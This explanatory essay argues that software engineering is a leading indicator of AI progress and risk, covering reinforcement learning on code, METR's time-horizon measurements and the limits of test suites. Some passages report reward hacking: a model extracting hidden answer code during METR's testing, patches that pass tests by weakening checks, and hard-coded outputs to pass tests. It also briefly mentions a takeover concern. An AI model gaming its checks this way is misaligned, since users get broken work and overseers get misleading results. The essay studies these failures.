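# Why software engineering is a leading indicator for AI capability and risk

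## The claim and what it would mean for it to be true

AI systems took over parts of software engineering earlier than they took over parts of most other skilled work, and many researchers now watch coding as a leading indicator for AI as a whole. A leading indicator is a measure that moves before what it is used to predict. Economists watch building permits, for example, because houses go up some months after officials grant them. Similarly, the argument is that what AI can do with code this year helps predict what it will do in other fields later, and the dangers that will come with it.

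The argument rests on four observations. Anyone can check code by running it, models can train on a great deal of public code, AI companies have put much of their effort into coding, and AI research consists partly of writing software. Understanding why these might matter requires a rough idea of how a language model learns to program.

### From predicting text to fixing a bug

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. In pretraining, engineers feed it trillions of fragments from books, web pages and public code. At each position, the model gives some probability *p* to the fragment that really came next. The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Suppose the training text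 contains many functions that average a list of ratings. Given `sum(ratings) /`, the model learns to put most of its probability on `len(ratings)`, the length of the list, because that is what programmers usually write. This is also a common bug, because the program divides by zero and crashes if the list is empty. Pretraining pushes the model towards what people wrote, including their mistakes, and doesn't require anyone to run the code.

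Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to score well on tasks. The model attempts a task, such as repairing that function, perhaps eight times, and each attempt receives a score. If three attempts succeed and five fail, the training program adjusts the weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Someone has to supply a way of scoring, but nobody has to write out the right answer. The score may come from people who compare answers or, for code, from a verifiable reward, which is a training score that an automatic check computes in place of a human judgement. Over many thousands of tasks, habits that raise the score, such as rereading an error message or trying an empty list, become more frequent, even if nobody described them to the model.

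After both stages, the model still only produces text. A coding agent is a language model set up to read files, write code, run commands and react to the results over many steps. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* dates the shift from autocomplete tools to these agents largely to 2025 and 2026.

For example, someone at an online shop might ask a model to fix product pages that crash when a product has no reviews. The model writes a command that searches the project for the word "ratings". The surrounding program runs the command and appends the output to the text that the model reads next. The model opens the file, finds a function that divides by the number of ratings, and writes a short test that calls it with an empty list. The test fails with a division-by-zero error and a line number. The model changes the function to return no value for an empty list,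 then runs all of the project's tests. The new test passes, but an older one now fails because the page template tries to round the missing number. The error message includes the template's name, so the model edits the template to display "No reviews yet" and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before accepting it.

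The error messages and test results are execution feedback, which is information gained by running code. Without them, the agent would have handed over its first edit, which broke the page in a new way. But no test determined whether a product without reviews should display zero stars or a sentence saying it had no reviews, so the agent chose one.

SWE-bench, a standard test of coding agents, has the same form. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model receives a real open-source code base and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

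### Two claims in one argument

People who treat coding as a leading indicator usually claim both that AI automates coding before most other skilled work and that automating coding matters more than automating another job of similar size would. Neither claim implies the other. For example, computers beat the world chess champion very early, in 1997, but little outside chess changed as a result.

One piece of evidence for the timing claim is the fast improvement on tests such as SWE-bench. Gradient Institute reports that the best models fixed about a third of the 500 problems in the human-checked version of SWE-bench in mid-2024, and roughly 95% two years later. It also warns that a clearly described problem is easier than an ambiguous request inside a sprawling system. But a claim about order needs a comparison with other kinds of work. Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*,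 a September 2025 essay, attempts one based on one informed practitioner's judgement. It argues that the quality of chat had levelled off, that few people gain directly from better theoretical mathematics, and that novel science was still too unproven to aim at, while coding kept improving in ways ordinary users could feel.

The claim about consequences depends on the work programmers do at AI companies. Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). If agents take over most of the engineering, the company can build the next model sooner, and that model may be even better at engineering. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. This figure is self-reported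 and measures the volume of code.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research nonprofit METR, expects this loop to produce systems capable of overpowering human civilization in a conflict. The article also notes that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested, and that even most people with these worries think the extreme risks are a few years away.

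### Three readings of "leading indicator"

Even with both claims stated, "leading indicator" can mean quite different things, and evidence that supports one meaning may be useless for another.

On the *preview reading*, improvements in general capability show up first in coding and later in other work, such as law, accounting and laboratory science. If this is right, other kinds of work should pass the same milestones as coding, in roughly the same order and after a lag that one can estimate. The best test is work that can't be checked automatically. If models that have become good at code later become good at choosing a research direction, for example, without special training for it, that favours the preview reading. Interconnects leans this way and expects coding agents to become general assistants, because an agent that can write and run code can do many other things on a computer.

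On the *engine reading*, better coding agents cause later AI progress by speeding up research. If so, AI should improve faster than growth in staff and computing power can explain, and the change should start after researchers adopted the agents and be largest where they use them most. There is already some evidence of this kind. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores there had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. However, Mother Jones adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

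On the deflationary *special-case reading*, coding leads only because it has automatic checks, plentiful data, and companies determined to succeed at it, so progress in coding predicts little about work that lacks these conditions. This reading gains support if progress elsewhere depends on the conditions rather than on how much time has passed, so that AI improves quickly at mathematics with checkable answers, as it does at code, but barely improves at work that needs judgement. It loses support if work without those conditions catches up anyway.

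The preview and special-case readings contradict each other about what will happen to other work, but the engine reading is compatible with either. Coding could be a poor guide to what AI will do for lawyers and still, by speeding up AI research, hasten the systems that eventually replace them. If every AI company banned its staff from using coding agents tomorrow, the engine reading predicts that AI progress would slow down. A pure preview reading predicts that progress would continue much as before, because it treats coding as a sign of progress rather than a cause.

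### METR's time horizon

Much of the discussion relies on one measurement, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model itself runs. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than the humans were.

METR has about 230 tasks, from a second's work to more than 20 hours'. For most of them it pays experienced professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; for others a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times. As METR (2026) sets out in a post of March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, a curve relates the chance of success *p* to the task's length *t*:

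$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Each model has its own fitted values of *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*). The difference between the two horizons can be large. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over 1 hour.

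A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times used to measure task length to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't yet know the project.

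*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates for recent models are closer to four months. The table's figures up to February 2026 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The May figure comes directly from METR, and the November figure comes from press accounts of a METR update on a larger set of tasks.

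| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026, enlarged task set | about a human working week |

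From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold in under three years. No plausible measurement error could explain that growth, but the individual values near the top are less reliable.

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot. None of the tasks ran over 30 hours, so once a model solved many of the hardest ones, few unsolved tasks were left to set an upper limit on the estimate.

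By then METR had also corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty that made every model's curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

The corrected figure is still sensitive to results on a few tasks. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon dropped from twelve hours to nine. The better record gave a lower horizon because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had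 not trained on any of them. All these values lie inside the published interval, which is wide.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the November reading. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the working-week figure and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The old 16-hour limit does not directly apply, because METR added much longer tasks. But "about a week" is still a rough figure, because *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the lengths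 of the new tasks as estimates, and METR's March analysis found that only 80% of its earlier estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length.

A deeper limit is the choice of tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and are scored automatically. (METR has found similar trends in other domains, at very different absolute levels.) The time horizon is therefore already largely a coding measure, and treating it as a measure of general capability in order to show that coding tracks general capability compares coding with itself. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about AI replacing human workers. It relies partly on METR's own list of differences from real work, such as the absence of other agents to coordinate or compete with. This conclusion seems too strong given a 180-fold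 change, but Witkin is right that the hours measured on these tasks do not carry over to office work.

Figures from inside OpenAI give some idea of the discount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tasks, by contrast, agents had a 50% success rate at tasks a week long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the benchmark misleads about both the level and the growth of what AI can do. He has a strong case on the level, though the two measures define tasks and success differently. His case on growth is less clear, because OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). This suggests that the task length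 they could manage at a given success rate had at least doubled in seven months.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both the special-case reading and a preview reading with a long lag predict this kind of gap, and only repeated measurements on the same tasks could tell them apart.

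## How running code trains a model to write it

Programmers have always checked code by running it, and AI developers now do this millions of times to decide which of a model's behaviors to strengthen. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the main reason it matters that anyone can check code by running it. How well the method works depends on practical details, such as how hard the tasks are and how much a single pass-or-fail result reveals about a hundred steps of work.

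### One training step

To turn the online shop's crashing product pages into a training task, the developer puts the bug report and the shop's unfixed code in a container, a sealed-off software environment with the right libraries installed. The developer also writes or collects tests that the model never sees. One loads the page of a product without reviews, which crashes on the unfixed code. The others pass on that code and check that the model's change doesn't break anything else. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built its training tasks from the same parts, using real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

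*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs such a task. For each attempt, the training system starts a container, and the model works inside it as a coding agent. When the model stops, the system extracts the model's changes as a patch, a list of the lines added and removed. It applies the patch in a second container and runs the hidden tests there. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The system then deletes both containers and sends the score to the program that updates the model's weights.

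Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix the shop's bug, and two pass. Three correct the division but leave the page template broken, two edit the wrong file, and one runs out of steps. All six failures score 0, even the three that were nearly right.

### From scores to changed weights

A widely used way of turning these scores into an update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

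$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of attempt *i*, *K* is the number of attempts, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's advantage, or how much better it did than the group. In the shop example, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the two passes together have as much influence on the update as the six failures.

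The training program then makes everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its reasoning, commands and edits, more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A larger advantage causes a larger change. The program also limits the size of each update, because one group of attempts provides little evidence. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes typical limits. A good attempt stops raising a text fragment's probability once it is 28% above its old value, and a bad attempt stops lowering it once it is 20% below.

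Comparing attempts within a group gives rare successes extra weight. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

Earlier systems were more complex. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, describes CodeRL, a 2022 system that learned to write programs from descriptions. CodeRL penalized some failures more than others and trained a second model, called a critic, to help judge the programs. GRPO replaces the critic with the group average. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed that training with automatic checks works at large scale, mainly on mathematics and short programming problems. Repairing a whole code base takes many more steps than solving these problems and requires a much more elaborate check.

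### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero if all eight fail. In both cases, the developer has paid for eight attempts whose test results provide no information about how to change the weights.

This waste is common when tasks are too hard or too easy. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task fails all eight attempts about 66% of the time. With a 25% chance, it fails all eight about 10% of the time, and with a 50% chance, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1% of the time. With a 95% chance, all eight pass about 66% of the time. The most useful tasks are therefore those the model solves only sometimes. As the model improves, it starts to solve these every time, so a developer needs a continuing supply of harder tasks.

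The simplest remedy is to choose tasks by difficulty. For mathematics and science, *GLM-5* describes keeping problems that the previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. The second condition removes many problems that are impossible or have a wrong answer key. Making more attempts per problem also helps. *GLM-5* used 32 in its reasoning training. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, going from 8 attempts to 32 cuts the chance that they all fail from 66% to 19%, but takes four times as much compute.

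Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences between scores. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but the developer subtracts 0.01 from one score because that attempt was slightly long-winded. The standard deviation is now tiny, so dividing by it gives the long-winded attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to fail. The coding-tool company Cursor removed the division for this reason, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Without the division, the long-winded attempt's advantage is about −0.009.

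Whatever the formula, a model must solve a problem at least once before training can reinforce the solution. Some researchers therefore argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it did only that, the model's average score should rise during training, but the number of problems it solves at least once in many tries should stay flat. Cursor found that both rose throughout training. This suggests that training does more than improve reliability, though the evidence comes from Cursor's own tests and does not show how far beyond its starting abilities a model can go.

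### Two training efforts and their results

Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried to get past the first-success problem with hints. They had 817 training environments and an open 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved only 9.4% of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench. When an attempt failed, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the correct patch and the error output and wrote a short hint, such as the name of the file that needed changing. The weaker model then tried again with the hint. On average, hints raised the number of successful attempts from 138 to 165 out of 817.

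They trained the model on pairs of attempts at the same task, one passing and one failing. The method, direct preference optimization, makes the passing attempt more probable relative to the failing one. Unlike GRPO, it uses a fixed collection of attempts, so the developer doesn't need to keep thousands of containers running while the weights change. After one round, the model solved 22.4% of SWE-bench Verified without hints.

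The comparison runs suggest that the hints contributed little to the improvement. When Da and colleagues left out the hinted attempts, the model reached 19.8%. When they trained it only to imitate attempts that had passed the tests, without learning from failures, it reached 20.8%. Both scores differ from the full method's by less than the reported errors of about 3.5 points. Some of the training attempts also came from Claude, so the weaker model was partly copying a stronger one. Every version used unit tests to pick out the attempts worth learning from, and every version at least doubled the original score.

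Cursor, which sells a coding product, trained Composer 2 in a much larger effort. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on mostly code before starting reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning ran in copies of the Cursor program, with the same tools that customers' agents use. The model never trained on the same task twice, and in later stages Cursor gave it more of the tasks that had taken it many turns. Besides correctness, the reward included a penalty for length and rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor added further rewards when the model developed bad habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

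| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, Cursor's own test | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, tasks at a command line | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, bug reports in several languages | 65.1% | 73.7% |

Cursor measured these scores with its own setup. Kimi's developer had reported 73.0% for the original model on SWE-bench Multilingual, and compared with that figure there is almost no gain. The biggest improvement is on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers and therefore resemble the training tasks most closely. That improvement is useful to Cursor's customers, who work in the same program. It also suggests that training helps most on tasks similar to the training tasks. The table doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra code the model was trained on first.

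*GLM-5* reports that the model's developer assembled more than 10,000 environments from real software projects, over ten times as many as Da and colleagues had a year earlier.

### Slow tests, long attempts and one score at the end

Checking a competition mathematics answer against an answer key takes a fraction of a second, but checking a software repair requires assembling a working copy of the project and running its tests. Masud and colleagues therefore class the software check as "executable, expensive". The container that holds the working copy must also behave the same way every time, even with thousands running at once. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties of training coding agents.

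Amazon's records cover two weeks of October 2026, when its system created 3.1 million containers for 122 training runs. In three of the four groups of runs, the processors that update the model spent 65–78% of each step waiting for finished attempts. In sampled runs, containers sat idle for 74–91% of their lifetime while the model produced its next action. Running the tests took 8–11% of step time with one set of tests per attempt and 38% with two. The containers cost an estimated 2–4% as much as the graphics processors (GPUs), so idle GPUs are the greater expense.

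Developers reduce the idle time by updating the model as soon as one group of attempts is complete, while slower attempts continue. However, a long attempt may begin under one version of the model and finish after several updates, so its advantage reflects a slightly outdated model. Cursor limits this mismatch by sending new weights to the machines in the middle of an attempt. Other methods reduce the time spent starting containers. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system that loads pieces of a container only when the agent needs them, and *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes one that uses no containers, which reduces storage to about 100 megabytes per environment.

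Faster machines don't make the score more informative. An attempt may involve fifty commands and edits, all of which receive the same advantage. If the model wasted ten steps in the wrong folder before finding the bug, a pass makes those steps more probable too. Over thousands of tasks the errors tend to cancel, because detours appear more often in failures than in passes, but averaging them out takes a lot of practice and compute. Cursor relies on a single final reward even for very long jobs, in which the model periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. All the text in the chain gets that reward, so summaries that preserved the important facts become more probable along with the edits.

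Some developers add intermediate scores. One system in Masud and colleagues' survey gives credit for code whose structure resembles a known solution, and others train a model to score individual steps. Another system, SWE-RL, skips the tests and scores a patch by its similarity to a human-written one. This takes much less computation, but it can penalize a correct repair that looks different.

### Letting the model judge its own failures

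*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., October 2026) proposes behavioural self-rewarding, a way to learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Tests still determine which attempts pass. The model that made the attempts then compares the failures in pairs and picks the one in each pair that made more progress, for example by searching the relevant code, gathering evidence or making a sensible edit. In the shop example, it should prefer the attempts that fixed the division but broke the template over those that edited the wrong file.

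A program combines the pairwise choices into a ranking and gives failed attempts a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. A pass still scores 1, so no failure can score higher than a pass. Attempts near the middle of the ranking get neither, which reduces the effect of arbitrary choices between similar failures.

Under GRPO, these small scores could cause the same trouble that Cursor found. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and the best gets +0.15, the worst gets −0.15, and the rest get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best failure an advantage of +2.0, higher than the +1.73 for a real pass in the earlier example. Wu and colleagues used a different formula in their experiments, which only subtracts the average score of the other attempts. It gives the best failure +0.17, compared with +0.86 for each pass when two of eight attempts pass.

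They trained two open models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 4,578 tasks. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, which could require 512 containers at once. After 400 updates, the smaller model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified with self-rewarding and 32.1% without. After 270 updates, the larger model solved 35.5% with self-rewarding and 34.4% without. Random bonuses of the same size brought no improvement, so the ranking seems to be informative. The comparisons added about 20% to training time, but 270 updates with self-rewarding beat 400 without it.

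The gains are small. The reported error margins, mostly about one point, come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. The name "self-rewarding" also overstates the method's independence, because the judging model sees the correct patch while it compares the failures, which would make the method harder to apply to a problem that nobody has solved. These models are also far weaker than the leading ones, which may have less to learn from their failures or may be better at judging them.

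### The same feedback after training

Execution feedback is still useful after training. At the online shop, an error message led the agent to the page template it had broken. The message changed what the model wrote next by adding to the text it was reading, without changing its weights. A lawyer's AI assistant gets no error message when it drafts a bad clause.

Training can also teach a model to use this feedback well. Masud and colleagues describe RLEF, a method in which the model writes a program, sees the results of running it, and revises it over several turns before receiving its score. This rewards the model for reading error messages carefully, a skill it can also use when working for a customer.

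Tests also let an agent try several solutions and keep the best. Da and colleagues had their model write 32 patches for each problem. At least one was correct for 38.4% of problems, while a single patch was correct only 22.4% of the time. A perfect check would therefore have reached 38.4%. The hidden tests aren't available in real use, so the team trained another model to choose among the patches. This raised the success rate to 27.8%, about a third of the way to the maximum, so mistakes in choosing patches limited the result as well as mistakes in writing them.

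In practice an agent has to rely on the project's existing tests or write its own. The smaller models don't always test their work. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model ran tests after editing in only about 30% of attempts, and self-rewarding raised this by just one percentage point.

### Which kinds of work allow this practice

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, generalizes from examples like these in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check, such as inventing a diet, which takes a moment to do but years to verify. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that matter: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check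 tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*, based on whether an AI can practise. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place; efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning an automatic process can score each attempt.

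The table below gives rough scores for four kinds of work on both lists. The first five rows are Wei's properties and the last three are Karpathy's.

| Property | Repairing code with tests | Competition mathematics | Drafting a contract | Running a drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Mostly: people agree on whether it works, less on whether it is well written | Yes | Partly: lawyers agree on blunders, less on the best clause | Yes, if researchers fix the outcome in advance |
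| Fast to check | Seconds to minutes | Under a second with an answer key | Hours of a lawyer's time | Months or years |
| Many checks at once | Yes, at some cost | Yes | No, without more lawyers | No, without more patients |
| Check tracks quality | Fairly well, depending on the tests | Very well for the answer, less for the reasoning | Poorly: a flaw may surface only in a later dispute | Fairly well in a large trial |
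| Ranks solutions | Partly, for example by speed | No, an answer is right or wrong | Yes, by opinion | Yes, by size of effect |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Yes for the draft, no for the negotiation | No |
| Efficient | Yes, though containers and long attempts cost money | Yes | Drafting is cheap, checking is not | No |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Only if a model stands in for the lawyer | No |

Competition mathematics does at least as well as coding on almost every row, so verifiability can't fully explain the attention coding gets, though it helps explain why AI improved so quickly at both. Contracts and drug trials do badly for different reasons. A model can draft the same contract a thousand times overnight, but there is no automatic way to tell which draft is best. A drug trial gives a clear numerical result, but only after months with real patients, who can't be reset for another attempt.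 A reliable grader would make legal drafting trainable in much the same way as code, whereas drug development would need an accurate simulation of the human body.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Reading a stranger's program to see whether it is correct is slow, but once somebody has written thorough tests, anyone can quickly check any number of programs against them. Code is easy to check partly because software engineers had already done much of this work, writing tests for their own purposes long before language models existed.

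The verifier's law is plausible and should be roughly true given how GRPO works, since training requires many meaningful scores. Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than this argument from mechanism. He observes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with the easy ones. A proper test would require people to grade the same unverifiable work year after year, and METR's tasks on designing evaluations are an early attempt at this.

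## What passing the tests leaves unchecked

Training with verifiable rewards makes a model better at whatever the tests check. A test suite runs a program on a small sample of the inputs it might receive, often ones someone chose while fixing a particular bug. The user wants the program to work on all the other inputs too, and wants qualities unrelated to inputs, such as code the next programmer can understand.

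### A wrong patch that passes

The online shop's product pages crashed because a function divided by the number of ratings, which was sometimes zero. One repair checks for an empty list:

```python
def average(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return None
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Another catches any error at all:

```python
def average(ratings):
    try:
        return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
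    except Exception:
        return None
```

In both versions, the page displays "No reviews yet" when the function returns `None`. The hidden tests load the page of a product without reviews, so both repairs pass. But suppose the shop later imports 200 reviews of a product from another site, and one stores its rating as the text "5" instead of the number 5. Python can't add text to a number, so with the first repair the page crashes, and somebody finds the bad record. With the second, the page displays "No reviews yet" for a product that has 200, and nobody at the shop gets an error message.

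*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a real repair of this kind in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error saying that its coordinates were imaginary. An AI tool fixed this by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, while the human programmers corrected the check itself. Both patches passed the benchmark's tests, but the AI's patch also lets through imaginary coordinates, which the library is supposed to reject.

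A few tests can easily miss a mistake. If a program gives wrong answers on a fraction *f* of inputs, *n* randomly chosen tests all miss the mistake with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a mistake that affects 1% of inputs, ten tests miss it about 90% of the time, while 764 tests miss it about 1 time in 2,000.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average number of tests per problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, from about 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The original tests had missed a mistake in one ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. They also found 18 defects in the benchmark's own reference solutions.

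Those models are long out of date, but Liu and colleagues' finding about test selection still matters. In their study, 16 selected tests per problem caught nearly as many wrong programs as 764 did. They chose the tests based partly on which ones had caught other models' mistakes. A small suite can therefore be very good if its builders know which mistakes to expect, but anticipating them gets harder when a new model makes new ones.

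### Qualities that tests rarely measure

Even a test suite that covered every input would be a poor measure of the code's clarity. If the agent copies the averaging function into five files, all five copies work and the tests pass. The duplication causes a bug a year later, when a programmer changes the rule in four of the copies and misses the fifth.

Security is difficult to test because attackers choose inputs that ordinary users never would. A search box may pass its tests for every product name and still let an attacker read the customer records by typing a fragment of database code. Masud and colleagues report that training systems for finding and repairing security holes often have no reliable check to run, so they commonly score answers against labelled examples. The researchers also point out that the goals of software conflict, so code may be correct but slow, or fast but hard to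 understand. Somebody has to decide how much each quality counts before a training program can combine them into one score.

The tests also don't check whether a fix fits with the rest of the system. The shop's other pages may already share a standard way of displaying missing values. An agent that invents its own fixes the bug but makes the code base slightly harder to maintain.

### How many passing patches are good enough

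Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches written by three AI tools that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmers changed when they fixed each bug. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then gave a language model the AI's patch and the human one, and asked it to write a test that one would pass and the other would fail. This method, PatchDiff, found such a test for 29.6% of the patches.

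A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by a little over six percentage points. The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate counts only the certain cases.

Correctness is a lower standard than acceptance by a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the models' results against that 68%, so an approval rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%.

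After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of these rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

The comparison disadvantages the agents because they had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. But it also favors them, because METR told the maintainers not to object to missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may well do better. The human fixes were small, averaging about 17 changed lines, so the study doesn't show how the gap changes with larger tasks.

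For a leading indicator, the trend in the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval matters more than the gap's size. If both rise at the same rate, a forecaster can subtract a constant from the test scores. The gap is well established, but whether it is widening is still uncertain. METR found that approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was slightly smaller than its 95% margin of error. The difference shrank to about 4 points a year when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

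Tests can also reject good work. In a July 2026 discussion of coding evaluations, OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests may be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. A correct repair might fail only because its error message is worded differently. In training, such a test penalizes a good solution.

Developers can remove many of these faulty tests by spending computing power on it. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent attempt each candidate training task four times. A second agent compared the attempts with the written requirements, and the team discarded tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. A model trained on 3,000 tasks that passed this and other filters did better on all three benchmarks in the comparison than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. However, the reviewing agent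 is also a language model and may miss the same errors as the agent it reviews.

### When a model learns to exploit the check

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that prices parcels by weight. The tests check that a 1 kg parcel costs £4 and a 5 kg parcel costs £9. The model writes a function that returns 4 for a weight of 1, 9 for a weight of 5, and nothing for any other weight. The function passes both tests but can't price a 3 kg parcel.

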